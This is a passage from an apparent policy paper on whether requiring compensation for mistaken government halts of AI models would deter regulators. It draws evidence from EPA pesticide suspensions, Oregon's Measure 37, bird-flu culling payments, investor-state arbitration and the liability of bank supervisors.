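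Suppose a small developer's model is worth $90 million if it publishes the weights now, or $100 million if it keeps them private and finishes testing. Waiting carries a 20% chance of a mistaken halt that cuts the value to $20 million. On average, waiting is worth $84 million, so the developer publishes now. If a fund covered three-quarters of the loss, waiting would be worth $96 million and the developer would wait.

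Compensation can also encourage owners to share what they know with regulators, according to Miceli and Segerson. A developer that sees a worrying test result but believes its model is safe has less to lose from reporting it if a false alarm will cost it only a quarter of its income. A fund that pays only for false alarms gives no such incentive to a developer that suspects the result is right. Reports from those developers matter most, and getting them would require penalties.

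## Evidence on whether having to pay changes what regulators do

If the chill argument is right, officials should impose a restriction later, impose it less often or drop it sooner when compensation is required. Legislatures have required compensation for restrictions in several fields, though never for halting software and rarely in a way that allows a clear comparison of what regulators do with and without the requirement. In each case, it matters most whether the money came out of the agency's own budget.

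### When the agency's own budget was at risk

From 1972, the federal pesticide law, known as FIFRA, required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to compensate people left holding a pesticide that it had suspended as an imminent hazard and then banned. Congress mainly had farm chemicals in mind, which dealers and growers buy in bulk before the season. The same law let the EPA issue an emergency halt order, which suspended a product before any hearing if there was no time to hold one.

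Under Section 15, the payment clause, the EPA owed money for suspending a pesticide only if it went on to cancel the product's registration, which is the license to sell it. If it suspended a pesticide and then found it safe, it owed nothing. The developer in the running example would get nothing under such a rule. The EPA had to pay when it was right, which should discourage an agency more than having to pay only for mistakes.

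Ferguson and Gray (1989), in *1988 FIFRA Amendments*, put compensation claims over the weedkillers 2,4,5-T and silvex and the fumigant EDB at more than $30 million, when the EPA's whole pesticide program cost about $60 million a year. Congress expected another weedkiller, dinoseb, to add as much as $40 million. The EPA also had to destroy the banned stocks, at an estimated cost of more than $195 million.

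The EPA didn't have the money to pay claims. It told claimants that it would hold their claims until it did, according to a statement quoted in the U.S. Claims Court's decision in *Cedar Chemical Corp. v. United States* (1989). At least one company had to sue to get its payment. Other federal funds eventually covered most of the early claims.

Members of Congress thought that paying for banned pesticides was slowing the EPA down. A House committee called its 1987 report *Soaring Subsidies for Banned Pesticides Stymie Safety Reviews*. Representative Mike Synar said that paying to dispose of EDB was "irrevocably compromising" the agency's efforts to suspend other unsafe pesticides. He complained that money spent on old bans left less for reviewing other chemicals. That is a real drawback of charging an agency, but it would arise even if officials never thought about the bill before acting.

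The EPA's use of its emergency power is hard to square with timidity. According to *National Coalition Against the Misuse of Pesticides v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1989), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., the agency had used that power only three times, suspending 2,4,5-T and silvex in 1979, EDB in 1983 and dinoseb in 1986. Each time, it still owed compensation to manufacturers as well as farmers. The 1979 suspension looked hasty, since the investigation began with a letter claiming that the weedkillers had caused miscarriages in eight women, and GAO (1980) found that the EPA had sought little independent review of the evidence before it acted.

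Congress then removed the burden by moving the payments to the Judgment Fund in December 1987. In October 1988 it limited automatic payments to end users, such as farmers, and left manufacturers with nothing unless Congress voted money for them specifically. Ferguson and Gray explain that these changes were partly meant to keep the payments from discouraging the EPA from regulating. If the payments had been discouraging it, we would expect more emergency suspensions afterwards. The agency issued none until August 2024, when it suspended a weedkiller called DCPA because of risks to unborn babies. EPA (2024) called this its first such action in almost 40 years.

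The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the duty to pay, because the 1988 law also made manufacturers update the safety tests on old products. Ferguson and Gray expected as many as a third of registrations to disappear, mostly because of the cost of testing, which would leave fewer dangerous products to suspend. Slow decisions also had other causes. In 1986, GAO blamed missing data and competing demands on the EPA's resources. In 1993, five years after Congress narrowed the duty to pay, the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Procedures for Regulation of Pesticides* found that formal hearings took more than 1,000 days on average.

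Chlordane, a termite poison, is the case where the cost of compensation could most easily have affected the EPA's decision. By July 1987, EPA staff had drafted a finding that chlordane's risks outweighed its benefits, but the agency did not suspend it. Instead, it made a deal in which the only manufacturer stopped selling chlordane and other holders could use up their stocks, which the EPA estimated at about two months' supply. John Moore, the official in charge, explained that formal proceedings would drain the agency's resources, might fail, and would let far more chlordane onto the market in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit's summary of his reasons does not include compensation. But letting holders use up their stocks left them little to claim for, at a time when claims still threatened the EPA's budget, and an official influenced by that would be unlikely to put it in writing.

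The D.C. Circuit also noticed that the duty to pay encouraged manufacturers to prolong disputes. A company fighting a ban could keep producing, because the EPA would normally have to cover the production cost of any remaining stock.

The dinoseb case gives some support to the opposite idea, that regulators find it easier to act when the money comes from outside their own budget. Cedar Chemical agreed to a permanent ban nine days after Congress moved the payments to the Judgment Fund, and lawyers for both sides later called that change good news. Cedar's lawyer also gave a simpler reason for agreeing, which was that the product had been off the market for a year and faced at least two more years of proceedings. Cedar was still waiting for its payment in August 1989, because growers had sued to keep dinoseb and the Justice Department would not release the money while their case was pending.

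The pesticide record is the closest match for an AI halt. It suggests that claims worth half a program's annual budget did not stop officials who believed people were in danger, but it can't show how many suspensions the EPA considered and dropped. Compensation for an AI halt could also be much larger. The $380 million payment under the sample clause would exceed the recent annual budgets of BIS, the Commerce bureau behind the June letter.

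Oregon's experience looks far less favorable to making governments pay. In November 2004, voters there passed Measure 37. If a land-use rule had reduced the value of someone's land since they or their family acquired it, the government responsible had to pay the owner for the loss or let them develop the land as the earlier rules had allowed.

By March 12, 2007, property owners had filed 7,562 claims covering 750,898 acres under Oregon's Measure 37, according to the encyclopedia article *Oregon Ballot Measure 37 (2004)*. Governments could not afford the billions of dollars at stake, and they waived the rules in every case but one. More detailed figures are unreliable. The Institute of Portland Metropolitan Studies (2007) built a database of the claims and found that local governments had improvised their own forms, leaving important details inconsistent or missing.

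The response to Measure 37 is the strongest evidence that a payment rule can change what governments do, and the measure's design explains most of that response. The measure provided no money, so a county that wanted to keep a rule had to pay from its own budget, while waiving the rule cost the county nothing. The harm from waiving was also slow and local, such as a few more houses on farmland.

Accounts differ on how much land the waivers changed. The Washington Policy Center, a free-market think tank, studied the first eleven months of claims and found that most involved small family plots, where other rules still prevented unsafe building. But later claims included shopping malls on farmland and gravel pits in residential areas. In 2007 voters approved Measure 49, which cancelled the waivers and instead gave owners permission to build a set number of houses. According to the Oregon Department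 of Land Conservation and Development, owners can still file claims over newer rules, but only if a rule restricts housing, farming or forestry and lowers the land's value.

Measure 37 exempted rules that protect public health and safety, so Oregon's experience doesn't show whether officials would waive a rule that was keeping people alive. Even so, Congress should avoid copying its pay-or-waive structure. If a halt statute let the regulator choose between paying the developer and lifting the order, but gave it no money to pay, the developer could file a claim on the first day and expect the regulator to lift the order, however dangerous the model was.

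### When somebody else paid

To contain an outbreak, animal disease officials routinely order farmers to destroy healthy animals along with sick ones, causing losses like those from a mistaken halt order. The US Department of Agriculture has paid farmers more than $1 billion for poultry destroyed since bird flu returned in 2022, largely with emergency money from outside its ordinary budget. It still aims to have an infected farm's birds killed within a day or two. Guaranteed payment is clearly compatible with speed, but it is unclear whether payment causes the speed, because a positive test leaves officials little to decide and no comparable American program has had to act without paying.

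Most of the research is on whether a promise of payment persuades farmers to report sick animals early, not on how having to pay affects regulators. The question matters for AI because developers, like farmers, often see the first sign of trouble.

*Norwegian farmers' vigilance in reporting sheep showing scrapie-associated signs* reports a survey on scrapie, a fatal brain disease. Of the farmers who answered, 71% thought it very important that the government pays for control measures when it finds the disease, and another 16% thought it important. Easy access to an official veterinarian mattered to 88%. These were opinions about what would matter. Farmers who knew the signs of the disease better were more likely to report a suspicious sheep.

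In Vietnam, the payments existed but came too late to help. Poultry farmers interviewed for *The Perceived Value of Passive Animal Health Surveillance* described waiting several months to more than a year, while their feed loans usually came due in two to four months. Many preferred to sell the birds quickly. Some thought government veterinarians gave better support to their own relatives. The sample clause gives arbitrators 180 days to decide. A company the size of Anthropic could easily wait that long, but a start-up might run out of cash first.

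It is also hard to use compensation to encourage both prevention and reporting. *An Assessment of the Economic Impacts of the 2019 African Swine Fever*, another study from Vietnam, draws on a theoretical paper by Gramig and colleagues, who argued that governments should use compensation to reward farmers for preventing disease and fines to make them report it. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting duty would fit that division. A fund could then pay developers for false alarms only if they had tested their models properly, and would not also have to encourage them to report problems.

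Farmers can rarely rely on private insurance instead. Several insurers in Britain covered bird flu before 2021. *Negotiating security and resilience* reports that many withdrew as outbreaks became more frequent and severe, and that the remaining policies were too expensive for producers.

Investor-state dispute settlement provides a very different test. Under many trade and investment treaties, this process lets a foreign company take a government to international arbitration over a regulation that harms its investment. If the company wins, the government pays, usually from general funds rather than the regulator's budget, and can leave the regulation in place.

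Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen (2019), in *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty*, compiled a dataset of regulations disputed between 1987 and 2017 and found that states had undone about 24% of them. This figure is hard to interpret without the rate at which governments undo unchallenged regulations, because some of the disputed rules were presumably bad and some were undone when a new government took office. Moehlecke and colleagues also found that states were more likely to undo a disputed regulation when the investor came from a country with deep ties to global supply chains. So governments seem to have been responding partly to a company's economic importance, which a leading AI developer would have whether or not it could claim compensation.

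The 24% covers rules that already existed when the company sued, but the chill argument is mainly about rules that officials never make. IISD's *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals* describes how researchers in Canada tried to study those by interviewing 51 policy insiders, mostly current or former officials with an environmental or trade role. They concluded that ministries had changed how they vetted proposals to take account of trade risks, including investors' claims. Interviews cannot show how many rules were dropped during vetting, or whether they should have been.

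Legal risk also deters only officials who know about it, so the effect may depend on how many competent lawyers a government has. *Do investor-state dispute settlement cases influence domestic environmental regulation?* (Berge and Berger 2021) centers its analysis on this kind of bureaucratic capacity. The amount of compensation matters too. The Banque de France (2026) notes that emerging and developing economies pay more on average than rich ones. It also points to uncertainty, since tribunals reach inconsistent decisions and most offer no appeal. American takings law after *Penn Central* is not much more predictable.

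A foreign investor in an American AI developer could try to bring a treaty claim over a halt, but only if its country has a suitable agreement with the United States. China and most of western Europe have none. South Korea and Singapore do, and a shareholder from either could claim for its own loss, which American courts generally don't allow. The main obstacle would be national security, because both agreements let a government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. Under the Korean one, arbitrators must accept that defense once the government raises it. The same clause would protect South Korea if it halted an American model.

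An investor would have only a slightly stronger treaty claim if Commerce justified a halt as ordinary consumer protection rather than national security. In 2014, arbitrators rejected a claim by Apotex, a Canadian drug company, over an FDA import alert that kept its products out of the United States. Treaty claims are therefore unlikely to worry an American official signing a halt order. They might worry officials in a smaller country that wanted to halt an American model for reasons other than security.

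### What officials say about being sued

Public bodies in Britain usually pay damages from their own budgets, so the British debate is a natural place to look for evidence. In 2008 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed that people harmed by a public body's "serious fault" should sometimes be able to claim compensation. Government departments opposed the proposal. In its May 2010 report the Commission still thought there were good arguments for changing the law on court remedies, as WiredGov's *Administrative Redress* records, but it dropped the proposal.

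Neither side knew how much public bodies were already paying. The Law Commission recommended that departments publish their compensation costs. The government piloted this with two departments but then decided not to require it, according to the Commission's *Administrative Redress*. The British record therefore gives little evidence on whether liability slows officials down, but it shows that the government rejected liability without knowing what it would cost. Congress could avoid the same problem by requiring regulators to publish every halt order, how long it lasted and any payment that followed.

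Bank supervisors are a better comparison for halt orders because they sometimes have to close a bank over a weekend, and their legal protection varies by country. Dijkstra (2017), in *Is limiting financial supervisory liability a way to prevent defensive conduct?*, surveyed senior financial supervisors across the European Union. Most rated the effect of liability as neutral or positive, which doesn't support the worry of the European judges in the Schneider and MyTravel cases. But the survey measured opinions rather than decisions, and senior officials may be reluctant to admit that fear of a lawsuit affects their work.

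*Legal Protection* (Khan, 2018), a paper for the International Monetary Fund, argues that protection from lawsuits helps central banks and supervisors stay independent. Khan reasons that a bank that can sue the people supervising it can use the threat to make them back off, even if it would lose. Developers with billions of dollars could do the same to a small AI regulator.

Lawsuits against financial supervisors also tend to push in the opposite direction from a halted developer's. They often come from depositors who lost money in a bank collapse and complain that the supervisor did too little, so a supervisor worried about being sued has a reason to step in early. If Commerce failed to halt a dangerous model, the discretionary function exception would probably stop the victims from suing. A new right to compensation for mistaken halts would therefore create legal pressure only against halting,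 and Dijkstra's survey does not show that this is harmless.

### Orders made in a few hours

Most of these officials had months or years to think about the cost. The Canadian ministries changed how they checked proposals, which takes lawyers and time, but the June letter to Anthropic went out without review by other departments. An official who decides in an afternoon has little chance to ask for an estimate of the government's liability, and is probably thinking mostly about what happens if the warning is true.

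Liability should have more influence once the first order is in force, when the regulator has to decide whether to renew, narrow or lift it. In the running example, that would help after day 10, because an agency facing liability would have a reason to act on the laboratory's correction. If the danger were real, the same pressure might lead officials to lift the order too soon, as some governments may have done with the regulations that foreign investors challenged.

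The effect of having to pay also depends on which department holds the power. Security officials are trained to worry about failing to stop an attack, and many would sign a halt order whatever it cost the Treasury. Commerce also has the job of promoting American business, so its officials may already hesitate to shut down a major exporter, and a possible payment would give them another reason to wait. On this evidence, reluctance to issue orders because of possible compensation would be a bigger problem under the FRONTIER Act, which gives the power to Commerce, than under the AI Kill Switch Act, which gives it to Homeland Security.

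The 1% charge suggested by the numerical model, which would be $3.8 million on a $380 million payment, is unlikely to deter either department from issuing a halt order. The EPA issued an emergency order for dinoseb when the expected claims were about two-thirds of its pesticide program's annual budget. An agency that had to pay the full $380 million itself would be closer to the position of Oregon's counties, and Congress would have good reason to expect a similar result.

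Having to pay even a modest amount could make officials prefer a deal to an order, as the EPA did with chlordane. A developer that agreed to withdraw a safe model would then have no order on which to base a compensation claim.
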